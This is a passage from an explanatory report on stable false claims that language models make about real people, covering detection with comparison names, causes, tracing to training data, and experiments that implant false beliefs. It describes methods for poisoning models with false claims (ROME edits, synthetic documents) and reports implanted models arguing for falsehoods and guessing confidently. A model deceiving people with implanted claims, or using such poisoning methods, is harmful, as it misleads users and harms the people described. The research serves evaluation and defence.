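Several of the 11 properties had very few testers, and a default guess could explain some of the successes. For example, "0" is the right number of victims for almost everyone. If GPT-4o answered "ambidextrous" for nearly everyone, that would explain its low score for handedness, since few people are ambidextrous.

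The eye colour result is more open to dispute. GPT-4o was often right even about people with blue eyes, which Staufer and Morehouse consider difficult to explain if it just gave the most common colour. But a name that suggests a Polish or Portuguese background can also hint at eye colour, and these were two of the most common nationalities in the study. Staufer and Morehouse accept that they can't rule out that GPT-4o guessed eye colour from names. Some of the groups they compared also contained only one person.

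Participants reported that 61 percent of the guesses were correct for information they had seen or put online, compared with 32 percent for other information. The difference suggests some memorization, but it doesn't hold for every property. Of the 30 people who tested their occupation, 25 said it was online, yet GPT-4o got only two occupations right. Much of the overall difference could come from gender and native language, which are easy to find online but also easy to guess from a name.

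GPT-4o didn't do better on rare names either. People who described their names as rare judged 45.6 percent of its guesses correct, compared with 50.0 percent for those with common names. Facts about a person should be easier to recall when the name is unusual, so for most participants GPT-4o was probably guessing from the name.

Seventy-two percent of participants said they wanted language models to correct or erase personal data about them. Participants saw no privacy violation in 87 percent of the outputs, but this may partly reflect what they chose to test, since fewer than 3 percent tested their phone number or medical conditions.

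### Testing a false value

Neither study scored false values. WikiMem can be extended to do so with a small change, which Staufer did not test. The evaluator puts the false value where WikiMem puts the true one, and adds the true one to the counterfactuals. In the example, Lyon then ranks first with a strength of 1.6, so under this wording the false claim is specific to Tarrant's name. The evaluator repeats the test with the other ten wordings and reports in how many of them Lyon ranks first.

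The false value has to come from a source other than the ranking, such as a complaint or an earlier batch of answers. One of the 101 values always ranks first, so an evaluator who simply picks the top-ranked value will "find" a false claim about every person whose true value doesn't rank first.

A high score also doesn't mean that users will see the claim. Suppose the probability of Nantes is 0.2 percent for Tarrant and 0.01 percent for the similar names. Its score is ln(0.2/0.01), or 3.00, which is higher than Lyon's, but only one answer in 500 would name Nantes. Nearly a third of the answers about Tarrant would name Paris, yet its score is zero. The score measures whether a claim is specific to the person and the repeat rate measures how often it appears, so identifying a stable false claim requires both.

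An evaluator can test a closed chatbot using repeat rates alone. The evaluator asks the same questions about Tarrant, about invented people named Odile and about invented people with English names, then counts how often "Lyon" appears in the answers in each case. The rates below are made up to show three possible results.

| Name in the question | Claim specific to Tarrant | Guess from the first name | Guess about anyone |
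|---|---|---|---|
| Odile Tarrant | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Other people named Odile | 5% | 85% | 88% |
| People with English names | 1% | 2% | 87% |

An evaluator who tested only Tarrant would see 90 percent in all three cases. People with the surname Tarrant would make a useful fourth group, because a surname can also suggest a birthplace.

The comparison needs at least 19 other names to reach the usual 5 percent significance level. If Tarrant's name were no different from those 19, it would have the highest repeat rate of the 20 only one time in 20, assuming no ties. A hundred answers about one other Odile would not replace the 19 names, because that one name might have associations of its own.

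### Choosing comparison names

One weakness of WikiMem's similar names is that a scrambled name can still lead the model to the real person. The subtraction then removes the association the evaluator is looking for. If the model gave Lyon a probability of 30 percent, instead of 5, for the similar names, Lyon's score would fall from 2.08 to 0.29, below that of Leeds, and the test would miss a claim specific to Tarrant.

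Wang and Song paired each of 995 public figures with an invented name and three control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname and one that differed from the real name by a single edit. When asked whether a name resembled that of a known person, three current models linked the one-edit names to the right public figure 66 to 95 percent of the time. The resemblance affected the models' other answers much less. In the labelling test, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation for about 1 percent of the one-edit names, compared with 17 percent of the exact names. It never did so for names that shared only a first name or a surname.

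A cautious evaluator would rely mainly on names that share one part with the real name. Names that are one edit away from the real name are still worth testing separately, because if a model repeats a false claim when the name is misspelled, users who mistype the name will also see it.

The three models also claimed to recognize 5, 15 and 20 percent of Wang and Song's invented names as real people, despite instructions not to guess. A single invented name could easily be one that a model claims to recognize, which is another reason to use many. LMP2's designers combined first names and surnames from different origins. A name like "Odile Kowalczyk" hints at nationality less consistently than most real names do, so tests using such names may understate how strongly a model guesses from a real one.

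A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also treat names differently even when they look comparable to a human reader. It might keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were in all 12.

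Nayeem and Rafiei compared 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens, matched on frequency, length and the group people associate them with. Inside the models, the single-token and split names systematically made different descriptive words more likely, for example in a hiring task. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the splitting caused this, because the names may also differ in how often they appeared in training. Still, a scrambled name such as "Enaj" will usually have more tokens than "Jane", so an evaluator would do better to compare names with the same number of tokens. This is easiest with rare names, because most tokenizers split them anyway.

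### Namesakes and added context

None of these comparisons can separate two people with exactly the same name. If another Odile Tarrant, a violinist, was born in Lyon, the claim will be specific to the name but true of somebody else. In a test of 2,000 facts about people and other subjects, *FactNet* (2026) attributed 34 percent of the wrong answers to confusion between related entities, such as those with similar names.

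Models often don't ask which person the user means. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models on questions that didn't specify what they referred to. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise guessed, without expressing any more uncertainty than usual. The questions weren't specifically about shared names, but a question about Odile Tarrant is ambiguous in the same way if two people have that name.

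Asking about "the structural engineer Odile Tarrant" would make it clearer which person is meant, but the added context can also influence the answer. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because details such as a home city can push a model towards stereotypes. A model might associate French engineers with Lyon and name Lyon for that reason alone.

WikiMem offers some evidence that context matters. Staufer put up to four true facts before the test sentence, such as the rapper 50 Cent's citizenship, birthplace and occupation before a sentence about how many children he has. This lowered both memorization rates and strengths in every model, although earlier research had found that such facts help to extract personal data. Staufer attributes the drop to the model spreading its probability over more plausible values. But if the sentences with similar names contained the same facts,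 those facts may have identified 50 Cent even under a scrambled name, so the subtraction would have canceled part of the association.

The evaluator can measure how much context affects the answer by adding the same description to the comparison names. If prompts about "the structural engineer Odile Tarrant" produce "Lyon" 90 percent of the time and prompts about other structural engineers named Odile produce it 30 percent of the time, the context and first name together account for about 30 points. Asking about her namesake, "the violinist Odile Tarrant," would show whether the claim belongs to the violinist. If the repeat rate is high for the violinist and low for the engineer, the model can distinguish the two when the question states their profession.

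Famous namesakes need particular care, especially those who have been famous for a long time. In Wang and Song's labelling test, GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to supply the public figure's occupation was 30.7 percentage points for people with sustained attention on Wikipedia and 7.3 points for those with a single month of high page views. Adding a warning that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure reduced the effect to zero. An evaluator could ask about Tarrant with and without such a warning. A false claim that disappears with the warning probably comes from the namesake, unless it disappears only because the model stops answering. The warning can make a model too cautious. When the text made a person's gender clear, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to state it in 11.2 percent of cases with the warning, compared with 8.0 percent without it.

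## Where stable false claims come from

If a model names Lyon as the birthplace of Odile Tarrant, but not of people with similar names, its training has probably linked her with Lyon. Researchers look for such links in the training text and the model's internal activity. Outsiders can rarely see either for commercial chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models. Much of it concerns errors about things other than people.

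### Facts that appear only once

A model can make false claims even if every document it learned from is accurate. Kalai and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can learn only by reading them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which builds on the same theory, contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from a rule.

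The proof uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About one in five further questions of the same kind will then concern somebody whose birthday the model has never seen. It can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With 99 percent probability,

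error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, m is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With s = 0.20, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the error rate is at least 18 percent minus δ. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8 percent minus δ.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so claims it gives a 90 percent probability are true about 90 percent of the time. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model, which has been trained on raw text but not yet trained further to be an assistant.

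The theorem sets a minimum on how many errors a model makes. It doesn't require the model to repeat the same error, and calibration makes such repetition unlikely. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.27 percent. In 15 answers, the chance that at least two dates match is about one in four, and the chance that all 15 match is practically zero. Calibration allows some stable false claims, but few compared with stable true ones. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 people's birthdays with 90 percent probability each, about 900 are true and 100 are false.

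*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) used controlled simulations to confirm the link between errors and facts that appear only once in training data. It also reports that giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, halved the error rate in some cases but made the model less calibrated. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. A stable false claim about a person whose true details appear in many documents therefore needs another explanation.

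Later training may be part of the reason models repeat the same false claims. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. They also show that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", guessing is always the best strategy. The best guess is the most likely answer, even if it is only slightly more likely than the others. Training for such tests could therefore push a model to give the same weak guess every time. This is an inference from their argument. It doesn't always happen, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

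### How one answer comes to dominate

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer an account that covers both scattered and repeated errors. They measure how strongly part of a prompt, s, is associated with part of an answer, o:

Ψ = ln [P(o appears in the answer | s appears in the prompt) / P(o appears in the answer)]

Suppose "Lyon" and "Leeds" each have a 1 percent chance of appearing in an answer about anyone's birthplace. Tarrant designed a bridge in Lyon, and dozens of articles mention her name near the city's. If her name makes "Lyon" 60 times as likely and "Leeds" 4 times as likely, the associations (the natural logs of these ratios) are 4.1 and 1.4, and the model will answer "Lyon" 60 percent of the time and "Leeds" 4 percent. If her name makes each city only 4 times as likely, the model will give each one 4 percent of the time, and its answers will vary.

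In Sun and colleagues' main example, a prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". The open model OLMo-7B continued with "Elton John", although Elvis Crespo was born in New York and John was not. Adding to the prompt that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely, apparently because John wrote songs for the film.

To find the words responsible for an error, Sun and colleagues put random parts of the original prompt into many new sentences and measured how often the same false output returned. The parts they identified also tended to appear with the false output in OLMo's public training text. Their theory is less well supported than their experiments because it adds up associations as if they were independent, and they present it as intuition rather than proof.

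Newer models make similar errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions. The models had to choose the scientist who matched a full description, even though a strong association pointed to somebody else. In the version that offered only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent.

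### Repeated falsehoods, crime reports and namesakes

The most obvious source of a stable false claim is a falsehood that appears in many documents. Kalai and colleagues cite three studies in which models reproduced errors from their training data, but their theorem excludes such errors because it assumes the training text is accurate. Researchers can test the effect directly by planting a falsehood in the training data. It is well established that models can learn false claims this way, but it is unknown how many of the stable false claims about real people began as published falsehoods.

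*HALoGEN* (2025) comes closest to answering whether models copy false claims about people from training text. It asked models to describe meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap. It then checked 100 invented meetings from each of three models against training text. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the meetings.

*HALoGEN* also examined 500 false statements about where American senators had studied. For the Llama models, it searched C4, a public web collection, because Meta has not released Llama's training data. The correct institution often appeared in C4. The search for text supporting a false statement covered only a sample of ten documents, so it could have missed some. *HALoGEN* didn't measure how often each false statement recurred, and a one-off sampling error may have a different origin from a stable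 false claim.

Invented software packages gave a different result. Of 73 packages OLMo made up, 28 had names that appeared in its training text. Across the models, some matching names referred to something else, such as a file inside one programmer's own project, and the model had taken them out of context.

Copilot falsely portrayed the court reporter Martin Bernklau as an offender. Role errors like this could arise in much the same way if a model links a name with the crimes mentioned beside it. The experiments on associations make this conjecture plausible, but they didn't involve crime reports. Magnussen and Böhme write that the causes of inaccurate personal data "are not yet fully understood".

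There is better evidence that models confuse namesakes. Magnussen and Böhme cite research in which models merged facts about different people or things with the same name, and Wang and Song's models assigned a public figure's occupation to ordinary people who shared the name. But Wang and Song supplied the texts themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that the models had merged these people during training. They also didn't test whether models repeat the same mistake about one person across answers.

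### Tracing an answer to documents

An evaluator can search a fully open model's training text for a false claim. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per answer. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the tool keeps an index of every position in the text, sorted like the words in a dictionary.

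The tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the long ones made up of uncommon words, and shows up to ten matching documents for each. If OLMo wrote "Odile Tarrant was born in Lyon" and that exact sentence appeared in an old news article, the evaluator would have a strong lead on the claim's source. A match for "was born in Lyon" alone would mean little, since thousands of documents about other people may contain it.

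Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Their examples cover a fact about Seattle's Space Needle, a Tolkien-style story and a mathematics problem, and none involves a false claim about a person. The tool also misses rewordings, so an article that calls Tarrant "a native of Lyon" would not match. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often lost the source of longer passages after variables and functions were renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

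### Training with and without a document

A more direct way to test whether a document matters is to train some models with it and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model learned from a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training text of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Its counterfactual memorization is

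mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. A news report about a student's suspension scored 0.28. Two near-identical articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because models could learn the text from other copies.

The same comparison works for a false claim if the evaluator measures the repeat rate instead of accuracy. If models trained on an article answer "Lyon" 80 percent of the time and models trained without it answer "Lyon" 5 percent of the time, the article raises the repeat rate by 75 percentage points.

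The result would be misleading if 50 articles made the same false claim. A model trained on a random quarter of the documents without one of these articles would have less than a one in a million chance of missing all the other 49. Nearly every such model would learn the claim from about a dozen of them. Each article's score would therefore be close to zero, even if the models answered "Lyon" almost every time. To measure the effect of a widely repeated falsehood, an evaluator would have to remove all the articles together.

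Zhang and colleagues also measure how much one training document affects a model's predictions for a different text, including text that a model has written. This could identify the source of a claim even when the wording differs. However, their models had only about 112 million parameters, and few laboratories could train hundreds of large ones. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure for the same purpose that needs less compute.

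### From probabilities to numbers of questions

Other tests of memorization measure how easily a model reproduces a training text. Usually the evaluator enters the start of a document and checks whether the greedy answer continues it exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this check can miss memorized text. In one example, the right token was only the second most likely at one point, so the greedy answer departed from the text there and never returned to it. With random sampling, the same model produced the right continuation 16.2 percent of the time.

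The number of samples needed follows from the same calculation as the chance of missing a rare claim. If a text has probability q in one sample, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches p when

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

With q = 0.162 and p = 0.95, the answer is 17 samples.

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the training text of the open model Pythia 2.8B. The greedy test extracted 1.3 percent of them, while random sampling could extract up to 9.04 percent. To check that this wasn't luck, they repeated the test on emails the model had not seen. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3 percent of the unseen emails had a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. Phone numbers were easier to extract if they appeared more often in the training text, and the same is presumably true of false phone numbers.

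Hayes and colleagues suggest that future research could apply the measure to any text a model might produce, including harmful text. It can be applied to a false claim if q is the rate at which the model repeats the claim in any wording. For example, if a model answers "Lyon" 30 percent of the time, "She was born in Lyon" 25 percent and "Lyon, France" 15 percent, counting only exact matches for "Lyon" gives 0.30, but the repeat rate is 0.70. Hayes and colleagues also describe a version that accepts small differences in the text. For biographical claims, this version could count the wrong answers as matches, because the text "born in Lyon" is more similar to "born in Leeds" than to "a native of Lyon".

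Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *ProPILE*, did a similar calculation for people who want to know whether a model will reveal their contact details. The expected number of questions before a detail appears is 1/q. They imagine a chatbot with 100 million users, 0.01 percent of whom ask for the same person's details ten times each. That makes 100,000 questions, so a detail with a 0.01 percent chance of appearing in each answer would appear about ten times. The table extends the calculation to other repeat rates.

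| Repeat rate | Expected questions until the claim appears | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Appearances in 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 | 70,000 |
| 16.2% | 6.2 | 17 | 16,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 |

Kim and colleagues tested whether the open model OPT-1.3B gave a person's own details a higher probability than other people's details, which WikiMem also uses as counterfactual values. It did for every type of detail except university affiliation, where the difference was not statistically significant. An automatically optimized prompt raised the average probability of the right phone number 57-fold, from about 1 in 16.5 million to 1 in 288,000. A developer could use such prompts to look for the worst case, but the resulting rate would be weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

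### Known and unknown names inside the model

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigates why a model answers at all when it lacks the fact. It examines Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content.

Researchers asked the models for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name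 feature.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time. Removing that feature's influence from the weights made it decline much less often. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer after they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

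They also found a feature in an older Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. That score doesn't cover people. The researchers left out basketball players, the only people in the study, because the model declined nearly all the questions about them.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names suppress this default. Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name was unfamiliar and nothing suppressed the default. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

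The mechanism can fail without interference. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also declined when the user asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

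Anthropic's researchers caution that they had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get these effects. Activating the unknown-name features was also not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The two false answers may illustrate the difference between a one-off sampling error and a stable false claim. Nothing connects Batkin with any particular sport, so the model would probably name several if asked repeatedly. Karpathy's name is strongly associated with deep learning, so the model could name the same famous paper each time. Anthropic didn't report repeat rates for either answer, but anyone with access to the model could test the Karpathy answer by asking again.

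If this is right, stable false claims should be most common for people whose names are familiar to the model but whose details are not. Huang and colleagues' results fit that pattern, since confident errors were most common for subjects with low to moderate Wikipedia page views. But they counted page views and didn't examine these features.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats the internal signal as a measure of how often a name appeared in training, not of whether the model's claims about it are true. It cites another 2026 study, which also found that internal states reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether that knowledge is true. Having a model decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar would prevent many invented answers about unknown people. It probably wouldn't prevent the model from repeating a false claim that appeared in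 fifty newspaper articles, because those articles would also have made the name familiar.

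## Experiments that implant a false claim

Tracing a false claim back to its source is difficult, so some researchers put false claims into models themselves. They then know that the claim is false and when and how it entered the model, and they can compare the model with a copy that never received the claim.

Implanting false claims lets an evaluator measure how well a test for stable false claims works. If the evaluator implants 20 claims and the test finds 18, its sensitivity is 90 percent, with an exact lower bound of 72 percent. Running the same test on the untouched copy of the model shows how often it finds a claim that nobody implanted.

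### Rewriting one association

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME rewrites one association by changing the weights in one layer of a model. They tested it on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both very small by today's standards, mainly to learn where models store facts.

To locate a fact in the model, the researchers ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which tends to stop the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If the right answer came back, that state mattered for recalling the fact. Over 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the correct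 answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

ROME then treats a middle layer as a lookup table. A matrix W turns a key k, which represents the subject's name, into a value v, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. Meng and colleagues compute the key k* for the name, search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and replace W with

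Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is close to zero when the model's keys for the two names have little in common.

Three scores measure the result. The first is the share of edits after which the false value is more probable than the true one on the edited prompt, and the second is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. The third is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old value is still true, where the model still gives the old value a higher probability than the false one. The table shows the scores for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a collection of false statements.

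| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a second network makes the edit) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All four methods score almost perfectly on the edited prompt. The other columns show that after fine-tuning with a limit, the model often didn't repeat the false claim when the prompt was reworded, while plain fine-tuning spread the false value to other subjects. One test edit implanted the false claim that the physicist Pierre Curie specialized in medicine. After fine-tuning with a limit, the model gave his field as medicine under one wording and physics under another.

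Suppose a model correctly gives Leeds as Odile Tarrant's birthplace, and an evaluator uses ROME to change this to Lyon. On the edited prompt, the model now assigns "Lyon" a probability of 97 percent and "Leeds" 1 percent. The edit scores 100 percent on this prompt because "Lyon" is more probable than "Leeds". The same is true for nine of ten paraphrases, which gives a score of 90 percent. For 16 of 20 other people born in Leeds, "Leeds" is still more probable, which gives a score of 80 percent.

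These scores compare the probabilities of the false and true answers, so they don't measure how often the model would repeat the false claim. On one of the nine successful paraphrases, the model might give "Lyon" 12 percent, "Leeds" 8 percent and "England" 30 percent. That counts as a success, although only about one answer in eight would name Lyon. Success also doesn't depend on the size of the lead. In CounterFact, ROME gave the false value an average lead of 97.9 percentage points over the true one on the edited prompt, but only 62.7 points on paraphrases. The third score covers other people born in Leeds, so unlike a name control, it could miss an edit that changed the birthplace of everyone named Odile to Lyon.

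### What follows from the claim

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether an edit carries over to facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit changes Tarrant's birthplace to Lyon, the model should also give France as her country of birth. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct across the models.

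The table gives GPT-2's results for MEND, ROME and MEMIT, a version of ROME that makes many edits at once. The examples assume an edit that implants the false claim that Tarrant has a brother named Bastien; both people are invented.

| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Bastien's sister? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Fact about the new value | What is the job of Tarrant's brother? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
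| Indirect description of the subject | Who is the brother of the engineer who designed a certain bridge? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Unrelated fact about the subject | Where was Tarrant born? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The last row shows the damage the edits did, since those answers should have stayed the same. The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every setting. They did worse on logical consequences for popular subjects, which have many more related facts to update. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

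A model can fail these tests even if the old fact didn't survive the edit. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures after ROME edits to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of them, gave no real answer in 45 percent, and produced a different error or unrelated text in the rest.

The best results came from putting the false fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and leaving the model's weights unchanged. This beat ROME, which edits the weights, by 29 points on LLaMA. The claim is gone once the prompt is removed, so a model can reason correctly from a claim it has not learned. An evaluator therefore needs something other than correct reasoning to tell whether a model has learned a claim or only read it in the prompt.

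### Prompts, edits and synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility. "Egregious" claims contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods. The rest concern events before or after the model's training cutoff, and one of these is a false report about a professional golfer's career.

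The researchers tried three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the best. For editing, they broke each story into single-sentence facts and then used AlphaEdit, a more recent method than ROME. For the third method, training on synthetic documents, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

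The researchers tested generality with tasks that didn't ask about the claim directly. After implanting the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models mostly answered as if the implanted claims were true, except for some egregious ones. AlphaEdit often changed one detail without producing a coherent set of answers.

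The researchers challenged both prompted and document-trained models on the false claim. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Document-trained models usually kept it unless it was egregious, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Longer reasoning didn't lead them to reject the claim either. In a test on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

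Slocum and colleagues chart most of these results as a "belief rate", which is higher than a repeat rate because it leaves out ambiguous answers. On events after the training data ends, the document-trained model declined to answer about 20 percent of the open questions. If 90 percent of its remaining answers asserted the claim, the repeat rate would be 72 percent.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were, starting with simple paraphrases of one story. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in tasks and estimates. Two models can therefore repeat a false birthplace equally often when asked "Where was Odile Tarrant born?" and still differ widely in where else it appears.

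### When answers and decisions come apart

That may help to explain a gap in the results of *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which trained eight models on short false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. With 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. The researchers then used the models' answers to seven yes-or-no questions to pick the capital from eight cities. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with copies trained on true statements.

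Part of the gap comes from the procedure, which can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the smallest model was inconsistent even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one. It favoured the answer that fit the false capital 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for the copies trained on true statements.

A correct direct answer didn't rule out an effect either. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 choices that changed from the true capital to the false one. Training had almost erased the model's preference for the true capital in these cases without reversing it, so a test that recorded only which capital the model preferred missed the change.

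Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts that falsely said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of 36 answers stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so an evaluator who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

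A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as arrests still led to the false arrest claim in 58.3 percent of answers. When a model wrongly describes a person as an offender, the false role and the details around it likewise need separate counts, because the model might change the date or the number of victims between answers but repeat the accusation every time.

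### Documents that say the claim is false

Negation neglect is a model's tendency to assert a claim after training on documents that label it false. This matters for claims about real people because newspapers often leave a mistaken article online with a correction at the top.

Slocum and colleagues similarly began every synthetic document with a notice that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the notice and identified the contents as false.

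An instruction to pretend worked better. The researchers trained a model on chats with a system prompt that said the claims were false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction at the top of a document reduced the effect but did not fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chat model learned the claims as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers.

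*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) recommends that 5 to 10 percent of fine-tuning text consist of false claims, each marked as false and paired with the correct information, so that the model learns to reject them. This doesn't directly contradict Slocum and colleagues' result, because their documents contained long arguments for the claim beneath a notice, whereas the vaccine examples put the correction beside each falsehood. A fact-check stating that Tarrant was born in Leeds, not Lyon, resembles the vaccine examples, while an old article with a correction at the top is closer to Slocum and colleagues' documents, which implanted the claim despite the notice.

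### Asserting a claim and representing it as true

A chatbot playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether such role-play changes anything besides the model's words. They used truth probes, which are trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They scaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

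For each of 15 historical characters, the researchers wrote false statements that the character would have believed. They measured how much training raised the probe's score for these statements. They also had the model assert each statement, challenged the model once, and separately asked it a question whose answer depended on the statement. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

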